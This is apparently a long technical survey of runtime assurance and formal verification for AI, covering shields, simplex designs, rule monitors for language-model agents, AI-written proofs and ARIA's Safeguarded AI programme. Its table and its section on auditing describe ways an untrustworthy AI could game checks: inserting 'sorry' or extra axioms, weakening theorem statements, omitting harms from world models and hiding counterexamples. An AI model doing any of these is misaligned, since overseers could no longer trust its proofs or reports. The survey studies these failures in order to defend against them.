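The entries in the table depend mostly on whether the AI delivers a finished output or acts continuously. An operator who receives a plan can spend an hour checking it and discard it if the check fails, since nothing has happened yet. If the AI is steering a car, the operator has to decide within a fraction of a second. The operator also needs a replacement for any blocked command, because blocking it doesn't stop the car.

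How well the method fits an AI system depends more on the task than on the architecture. Whether the system is a language model or a neural controller, there are hours to check a schedule for the next day's power stations but almost no time to check the commands that keep an aircraft steady in gusty wind. The same language model can write a program for inspection or work as a booking agent that must see the result of one action before it chooses the next. The May 2026 ARIA thesis similarly divides its applications into planning tools, whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees, and automated systems, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup receive a certificate for their combined behaviour.

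An operator can sometimes handle continuous control by having an AI write the controller as a program, which then needs to be verified only once. This works for the tank. It is much harder when the controller has to react to camera images, because nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises a pedestrian. Architecture therefore still matters, because engineers often choose neural networks for tasks that need fast reactions to rich data.

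### Shielding

Runtime assurance means checking a controller while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version for systems that learn by trial and error. A shield is a small program that removes or replaces unsafe actions and leaves the learner free to choose among safe ones.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner is trained to save energy without being given information about how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

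The program that builds the shield treats control as a game between the system and its environment, which may do anything a coarse model of the tank allows. The program finds every state from which the system can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the tank in one of those states.

This makes the shield act well before the tank fills or empties. If the valve opens at 94 litres, 6 litres may arrive before it can close again, which would fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the valve closes at 3 litres, the tank may be empty before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The game for this tank has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

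The shield depends on the specification and the coarse model, but not on how the learner works. It also applies during training, when a learner makes most of its mistakes. In one test, an unverified neural network learned to steer a simulated car round a block. The shield took two seconds to build. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

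Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded a network that played the submarine game *Seaquest* using only the screen images. The shield enforced two rules about when to surface, for example before the oxygen ran out, and the network scored as well as before. But the shield read the depth and oxygen level from the game's internal state, not from the images. A real vehicle has no such internal record. If a neural network has to estimate those quantities from a camera, the shield's guarantee depends on that network being right, so developers again have to verify or trust a network.

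### The simplex design

A shield works out the safe actions for every state in advance, which becomes infeasible as the number of states grows. The simplex design can check only the system's current state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the traditional simplex design, which combines an unverified main controller, a verified backup and a monitor that switches to the backup when danger is near. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

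Proving in advance that a backup always works can itself be very hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under software control. Their design repeats five steps:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A backup controller adds further commands that are meant to bring the system to safety.
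3. A decision module uses the world model to check that the whole sequence is safe, even if its last command repeats for ever.
4. If the sequence passes, it becomes the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays in place.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

Suppose the backup for the 10-litre tank is to add nothing. At 7 litres, a neural network proposes adding 2. Adding 2 litres and then nothing never takes the level above 9, so the proposal passes. If nothing drains and the network proposes another 2 litres, the level could reach 11. The decision module rejects that proposal, and the system uses the next command in the stored plan, which is to add nothing. Nobody has to verify the network, even though it might make bad choices at other levels, because the check covers only its proposal at the level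 the gauge shows now.

The proof of safety is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and at each step it either continues with that plan or replaces it with another that has passed the check. This backup plan in effect serves as the safety certificate that the main controller couldn't supply. The main and backup controllers can both be faulty, or even be neural networks. The operator must still trust the decision module, the world model and the measurement of the current state, and must have a safe initial plan.

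A decision module that rejected everything would also be safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove that the main controller keeps full control under three conditions. Each of its commands must leave a way back to safety, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. Real components will fall short of the last two conditions, which reduces performance but doesn't make the system unsafe.

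Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods. She says the main controller needs checking over as few as two steps, provided the backup can still recover. But the backup plan has to be safe indefinitely, so the long-term problem remains, and it becomes easier only if the backup is simple. She also says the design removes the need to specify a "holistic notion of safety", because the check is about recovery. But somebody must still define the safe states the system recovers to.

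For some systems, no fixed sequence of commands stays safe indefinitely. Suppose the tank must also hold at least 3 litres. If the sequence ends by adding nothing, a fast drain will take the level too low. If it ends by adding water, a blocked outlet will make the tank overflow. A rule that adds water only when the gauge shows a low level can keep the tank between 3 and 10 litres indefinitely. But an engineer has to prove that it does, so these systems still need a verified backup, although a very simple one. Mehmood and colleagues likewise suggest plans that steer a system to a state where a simple controller, already proved stable, can take over.

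### Tests with aircraft and robots

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that flew towards one another across a circle. The main controller sent each aircraft straight across, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The backup used the small ACAS Xu networks that verifiers now handle routinely. Proofs about those networks cover the advice they give in a single situation, so they don't show that aircraft stay apart over time. The test also applied the networks to groups of aircraft, although most analysis of ACAS Xu concerns two.

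With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-box simplex, set to keep aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart, and kept fifteen aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. It also interfered less than the networks did. When four aircraft crossed, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while black-box simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet, so they stayed closer to their intended routes.

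A margin of half a foot is possible only because the decision module could predict the simulated aircraft exactly. With wind and sensor errors, it would have to check every possible path, which Mehmood and colleagues described as intractable for large nonlinear systems. Speed is a problem even without wind. Their laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating fifteen in turn would be less than 4 times faster than real time. The controllers chose new commands every two seconds, which would leave time to simulate only about seven seconds of flight, but a right-angle turn at 3 degrees per second takes 30 seconds. An operator would need several processors or a faster simulator. A late check wouldn't cause a collision, but the aircraft would follow the stored plan instead of their intended routes.

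Robots with simpler motion were easier to check. For seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors or outside disturbances took at most 2 milliseconds, and the robots chose new commands every 300 milliseconds. Their main controller was a planner that used an explicit model to solve an optimisation problem at each step. The researchers produced unsafe plans by cutting the search short, so a planner can be dangerous even when its model is right. In a test with twelve robots, the decision module rejected proposals ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

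### Tasks without a safe fallback

All these designs need a state in which the system can safely wait. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could land, and aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. The circles count as permanently safe in their test because the aircraft model leaves out fuel.

A surgical robot halfway through an operation can't safely stop, and neither can a ventilator that is keeping a patient alive. A power grid has to match supply to demand every second. An operator could fall back on disconnecting some customers, but the specification would have to allow that harm. A geoengineering scheme that cools the planet by reflecting sunlight might also have no safe way to stop, because temperatures could rise quickly once it ended.

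Irreversible actions have the same problem. No later command can recall a virus from the environment or make a reader forget a dangerous recipe, so the decision module has to show that the action and all its later effects are safe. This is as hard as checking a finished plan, and running the check quickly doesn't help if nobody can write the world model.

### Monitors for a wrong world model

Shields and decision modules are only as reliable as their models. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the coarse model rules out, the game counts as a win for the shield, whatever happens next. The guarantee stops applying at that moment, and an operator needs a monitor to detect this.

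If the 10-litre tank already holds 9.9 litres, a monitor that detects rain may raise the alarm too late. Shutting the inlet also won't keep the rain out, so the backup would need an emergency drain.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the backup its own world model, with weaker assumptions, and a less demanding specification. In their example, a self-driving car follows a full book of rules in the situations its designers modelled, and a backup enforces a smaller core of safety rules in all others. The monitor should switch to the backup before the car leaves the modelled conditions. This is feasible for a known boundary, such as the edge of a mapped area, but not for an influence that nobody has thought of.

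A monitor may need only one reliable reading to detect that a permitted range is wrong. It needs many readings to detect a wrong probability, and it cannot detect an effect that no sensor measures.

### Checking language-model agents against rules

An agent that books flights or edits files usually has an easy fallback, which is to do nothing and ask a person. It acts by calling tools, such as a function that cancels a reservation, and a program can inspect each call before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) lets people write rules that block risky actions. Its rules stopped more than 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and prevented every traffic-law violation in the driving scenarios tested, adding milliseconds of delay.

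*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines such checks with verified plans. A language model first turns an airline's written policy into formal rules, which people inspect and correct. For each request, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language. The Dafny verifier checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policy.

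Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The agent plans to look up the booking, check that it is less than 24 hours old, and cancel it. The policy also requires the agent to confirm before cancelling that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. The verifier finds the missing step before the agent calls any tool, and the agent fixes the plan.

During the task, a monitor checks each proposed tool call against the rules and the record of earlier calls. If it blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for an alternative. The monitor also detects some errors in the world model, which here consists mainly of statements about what each tool returns. If a result contradicts one of these statements, the system stops.

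He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four language models. The agents broke none of the formal rules, whereas the alternatives complied in at most 93 per cent of cases. Task success was between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The perfect compliance follows from the design, because the monitor enforced the same rules the researchers used to measure compliance. The rise in task success is therefore the more informative result. The rules cover only tool calls. One of them requires a refund to be based on reservation data, but by itself it wouldn't stop the agent from misusing that data and paying ten times too much.

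The same rules worked with all four models, which is direct evidence that the method doesn't depend on which system produces the output. But all four were language models, so the test didn't cover other architectures.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 trials on airline and retail tasks, using two small models with about 9 billion and 20 billion parameters. The check intercepted up to 94 per cent of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without a violation. After a block, they completed the task at most 21 per cent of the time, and almost never on complex retail tasks. The agents that planned and checked their actions used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

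These results are weak evidence about formal checking, because the verifier was the same language model as the agent, with the rules in its instructions. After three rejections in a turn, the system let the last proposal through anyway. The results do show that blocking a bad action doesn't provide a good one to replace it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that no current system reliably turns safe individual actions into safely completed tasks at scale.

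Blocking actions can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which fixed rules improved both safety and task success, because the blocked action would have silently damaged records the agent needed later. He et al. attribute part of their gain to the verified plan, which gives the agent another action to take after a block. Their result doesn't show how much the plan would contribute in the setting Sah et al. studied, because the models and checks were different.

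A plan also lets a verifier enforce duties as well as prohibitions. A monitor that checks one call at a time can stop an agent from paying a refund too early, but it can't make the agent pay it later. A verifier that checks the whole plan can reject it if the refund is missing.

*ProbGuard* (2025) tries to predict violations without a written plan. It learns from 30 recorded runs of a task how the agent tends to move between situations, then intervenes when a violation becomes likely. The calculation adds only milliseconds, but the prediction is an estimate. A type of failure that occurs in 5 per cent of runs has about a one in five chance of never appearing in 30. The learned probabilities are also specific to one agent, so a new agent would need new recordings, whereas an airline's cancellation rules would stay the same.

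### Verification after further learning

If a network keeps changing, each update may invalidate earlier proofs about it. An operator can instead train a copy and replace the working network only after the copy passes verification. This is practical for small networks. Checking every ACAS Xu task in the 2026 competition would take six hours even if each used its full time limit, so the operator could train during the day and verify overnight. A controller that updates itself ten times a second would have to rely on checks of its commands instead.

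A shield remains valid through such updates, but it has to stay in place. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a learner after the shield has replaced its action. One penalizes the learner for the unsafe action, although this doesn't guarantee that the learner will stop choosing it. The other gives the learner the reward that the safe replacement earned, which leaves it no reason to avoid the unsafe action. A controller trained the second way could be more dangerous without its shield than one that had learned to avoid accidents itself.

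Continued learning also makes errors in the world model more likely to cause harm. A learner tries many actions and repeats the ones that earn the most reward. If the model wrongly permits a harmful action that earns a high reward, the learner may find it, even without intending to get round the shield. Once engineers correct the model, they have to rebuild the shield and recheck any stored plans. This takes under a second for the hot-water tank, but if a system's original check took days, its operator would need a fallback that stayed safe for that long.

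## Reliance on AI to write the models and the proofs

People write and correct the world model, though a computer may be able to rebuild the shield in under a second once they have corrected it. Until recently, people also wrote most proofs about software. Proposers of guaranteed-safe AI expect AI to do much of this work, so the method is neutral about resources only if more than one kind of AI can do it.

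### The price of proof by hand

The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Verifying it took about 22 person-years, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). That is about 420 lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying 100,000 lines would take nearly 240 person-years, even if the effort grew no faster than the code.

CompCert, a verified compiler that turns C programs into machine instructions, is the other standard example. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompCert's first version took about three person-years over five years. That version consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs formerly called Coq.

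DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested how well verified software resists attack in its HACMS programme. Attackers working for the programme made sustained attempts to break into real systems with verified components, including a manned helicopter, and those components withstood the attacks. The May 2026 ARIA thesis treats this as proof of principle, but adds that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

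### AI and mathematical proof

AI developers made faster progress on proofs in mathematics than on proofs about software. A proof checker can check each attempt immediately, so an AI can learn from huge numbers of attempts without people marking them. Ammann noted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that success on miniF2F, a set of competition problems written for proof checkers, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. By August 2025 Seed-Prover had reached 99.6 per cent, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to write olympiad-level formal proofs.

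By 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of them, and *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent in about a day and a half. Two outside mathematicians reviewed the result, and a version exists in Lean, the language for machine-checked mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, many with formal proofs. Wang and colleagues mention a reported proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, with a Lean version. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

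A valid Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove. In mathematics this is usually manageable, because the statement of a theorem is short and uses definitions from a shared library that many mathematicians have examined. Nobody has a comparable library for power grids or human cells.

### Programs with proofs

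DafnyBench tests the modest skill of restoring missing hints to 782 Dafny programs, with enough hints in each for the verifier to complete the proof. The best result in the original study was about 68 per cent. Bursuc and colleagues report a rise to 96 per cent within a year, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this figure combines the successes of all the models tested. The best single model reached about 89 per cent. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues reached 92.7 per cent with a system that revises its attempts after each error message.

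Bursuc and colleagues set a harder task, in which the AI received a specification and had to write both the program and the proof. It succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in much of the proof. The AI has to write more of the proof itself in Lean, but *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) argues that Lean suits untrusted AI better, because a small checker decides whether a proof is valid, rather than a complicated set of solvers.

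Results changed most during 2026 on a benchmark of about a thousand Rust programming puzzles. According to *VeriContest* (2026), the best model in May wrote a correct program for 97.5 per cent of the puzzles, a correct specification for 57.2 per cent and a valid proof for 13.8 per cent. It produced all three from a plain description for only 6.8 per cent.

Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for every puzzle. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours for $1,792. Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 puzzles with the longest known proofs in the original Verus task. Much of the rise therefore seems to come from better models, not only from the switch to Lean.

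Serbanuta and colleagues work for a company that built the verifier, and the programs in their experiment are short. The AI also received specifications that human experts had reviewed, so the experiment provides no evidence that the AI could have written the specifications itself.

### Proofs about whole systems

AI still struggled to write proofs about real software in early 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem from the seL4 project but could not correctly apply one of the project's own proof commands.

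By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had verified a whole kernel with the help of Claude Code agents. The kernel, xv6, is a teaching system with 6,657 lines of code and was not designed for verification. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework. Even if both authors worked on it every day, that is less than one person-year, compared with 22 person-years for seL4.

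The two proofs differ in scope. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once, down to the individual steps of each instruction. It doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, or guarantee that the system will ever produce output. The project also needed a lot of expert guidance. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the plan and worked closely on the abstractions and specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

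Wang and colleagues needed less expert guidance because CompCert's original developers had already decided what to prove and how to divide up the proof. One expert directed agents that moved CompCert's core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. *Ripple* (2026), a library of about 768,000 lines on computing with chemical reactions, had a similar division of labour. People directed and reviewed the work and supplied some of the mathematics, but wrote almost none of the Lean.

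AI also makes proofs easier to repair, which matters whenever engineers correct a world model or change a controller. Any change to xv6's source code can shift instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs across the whole kernel. An AI agent repaired them within several hours each time.

### Work that an untrusted AI can do

The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, but people did not have to inspect it because Rocq checks that the lines together establish one final theorem. This check also helps protect against errors in the 85,000 lines that specify what each kernel function does. If an agent wrote a useless specification for one function, the proof would fail wherever another part relied on it. People still need to read the final theorem and the model of the hardware.

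Anyone relying on an AI's proof also needs to check that it proves the right theorem. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and an AI could also add an axiom that makes the proof easier or weaken the statement without saying so. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if its statement matches the original byte for byte and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Bursuc and colleagues search for known tricks of this kind, including some that language models used in their experiments.

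A program can make all these checks, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

### Work that people have to audit

A proof checker doesn't help if the theorem is the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues first audited their agents' translation of CompCert, they found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True", even though the files compiled without errors. Agents could have proved every one of those statements, and the proofs would have been valid but worthless. The team completed eleven broad rounds of review, mostly by other agents, but proof work still exposed some defects that the reviews had missed. Nobody has proved that the Lean version is equivalent to the original, so the evidence that they match consists of these reviews and extensive tests.

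Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found a similar problem in how people report results. They reproduced a published method for generating verified programs and ran it on simple coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no condition on what the program should return. Dafny had proved other things about these programs, such as that they would finish.

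In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every program has to satisfy a named specification, yet between 11 and 15 per cent of the verified programs failed hidden tests. To show how this can happen, they give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 would pass verification.

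World models can fail in the same way. Suppose an AI writes the model of the water tank and assumes both that at least 3 litres drain away at each step and that at most 2 do. No run satisfies both assumptions, so a verifier can prove that every plan is safe, including 2, 2, 2. An engineer can catch this mistake by asking the verifier for one run that the model allows. But a model that leaves out rain would pass that test, because it contains no contradiction.

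Sometimes a failed proof exposes an error in a model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not finish a proof about how xv6 manages memory, and traced the problem to the official model of the RISC-V processor, which allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed. This error blocked the proof because it made the hardware look more dangerous than it should. An omission that makes the world look safer makes the proof easier instead.

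| Task for the AI | How people can check the result | What an untrustworthy AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a fixed theorem | Run a small checker | Withhold the proof or waste time |
| Translate a program or model into another formal language | Compare the two, run tests, or prove them equivalent | Change the meaning |
| Write a specification | Read it, and test it on good and bad outcomes | Leave out a requirement |
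| Write a world model | Read it, and compare it with data and expert knowledge | Leave out a way of causing harm |
| Search for a counterexample | Run the counterexample | Find one and report nothing |

### Whether AI helps where the difficulty lies

Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proofs. But in the passage that Ammann quotes, he says that "many of the greatest challenges arise earlier in the process, around modelling and specification". He adds that the help would come too late if it took a superintelligent AI to overcome those challenges.

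Ammann replies that AI can be a modelling assistant long before then. Experts would tell it what they want, and it would draft parts of the model, propose edits and point out surprising consequences. She compares this to the assistants that programmers already use. She doesn't want to fully automate world modelling, because the model would then contain the AI's mistakes, or its deceptions if the AI were scheming. She would train narrow systems to help human experts, who should still be able to audit the whole model.

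At first, VeriContest seemed to count against Dickson, since in May 2026 the best model was four times as successful with specifications as with proofs. The October result reversed this for short programs. Proofs are now easy to produce, but no comparable result exists for specifications. Researchers also measure specification writing less often than proof writing. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified programs, and only two of them require the AI to write the specification.

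None of this tests the modelling that Dickson has in mind. The world model for a program is mostly the definition of its programming language, which people have already written. For a supply chain, much of the necessary knowledge may not be written down anywhere. According to ARIA's programme page, one funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains while building mathematical models and looking for uses for them.

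Ammann's safeguard also depends on how fast people can read. The agents in the xv6 project wrote about 12,400 lines a day. If agents wrote world models at a tenth of that speed and a specialist could check 100 lines a day, about twelve specialists would have to read full time to keep up. Abstractions that let people audit more with fewer lines would help, and so would tools that show which lines matter most. But if the AI chooses those lines, people also have to trust its choice.

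### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with three strands. The first would build a language and platform for world models, specifications and certificates. The second would develop AI systems to use these tools, and the third would apply the results to physical systems such as electricity grids. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

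In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the tools.

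Later work supports his judgement about proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code can write whole Coq proofs and outperform systems built for that purpose.

ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its main applications to cybersecurity, while the first-round projects continued. According to the programme page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so if an attacker can get an equally capable AI that has no gatekeeper, a verified grid controller won't stop the attack unless the grid's software is also secure.

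Ammann took over as programme director from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, she also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. A funding call that ran until July invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids and water systems.

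ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, and don't include a finding that physical systems are too hard to model. The cancelled round would have been a good test of whether they are, so that question remains open. Dalrymple explained ARIA's move towards software by saying that AI may change society sooner than he had planned for and that work on information technology gives faster feedback. Those reasons would lead to the same choice even if grids were easy to model, though a sceptic could point out that software is also where world models are easiest to write.

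The new plan does reflect a changed view of where the work lies. Ammann writes that as AI proves more, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and audit these with AI help, so that a small team can supervise a much larger fleet of agents.

### A new kind of AI

An open question in the thesis that bears directly on architecture is how much AI agents can speed up formal work without anyone trusting them blindly. The programme is based on the assumption that they can speed it up a great deal, but Ammann acknowledges that this still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She plans to monitor whether alignment methods generalise across large advances in capability or "paradigm changes", and whether it is safe to assume that leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

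Finished proofs would remain valid if developers replaced language models with a different kind of AI. Dalrymple expects today's AI companies to use ARIA's open-source tools as training tasks, because a proof checker gives feedback that an AI can't easily cheat. The new AI could train on them in the same way if it also learns from feedback.

The proofs can also come from more than one AI product. Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten theorems to nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and seven of the models proved all ten with enough reasoning effort. All nine are language models, but Giacobbe and colleagues got their certificates for computer chips from small neural networks trained separately for each task.

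Other parts of the toolkit would need some rebuilding. ARIA is designing a database of programs, models and proofs that language models can work with directly and many agents can edit in parallel. An AI that doesn't work with text might need a different interface, though the formal content could stay the same.

A paradigm change could most affect the parts that rely on an assistant's judgement, such as drafting world models, helping people state what they want and looking for gaps in a specification. Researchers already rely on this judgement. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their most capable agents good at ensuring that specifications were meaningful, Wang and colleagues used agents to review other agents' translations, and Serbanuta and colleagues had an agent review the 349 specifications that tests couldn't check. No small program can confirm that such a reviewer was careful or honest.

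An untrusted AI can still help look for omissions from a model. An engineer can check an AI's warning that rain could fill the tank, but learns little if the AI reports no problem. An operator could therefore ask several different kinds of AI, since only one of them has to mention the rain. A new kind of AI might be useful here, even if nobody yet knows how to align it, because it may notice things that language models miss.

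Keeping the old language models as assistants should work well for writing proofs, since a proof for a short program already costs about a dollar. It is riskier for writing world models, because these have to keep pace with the new AI's knowledge.
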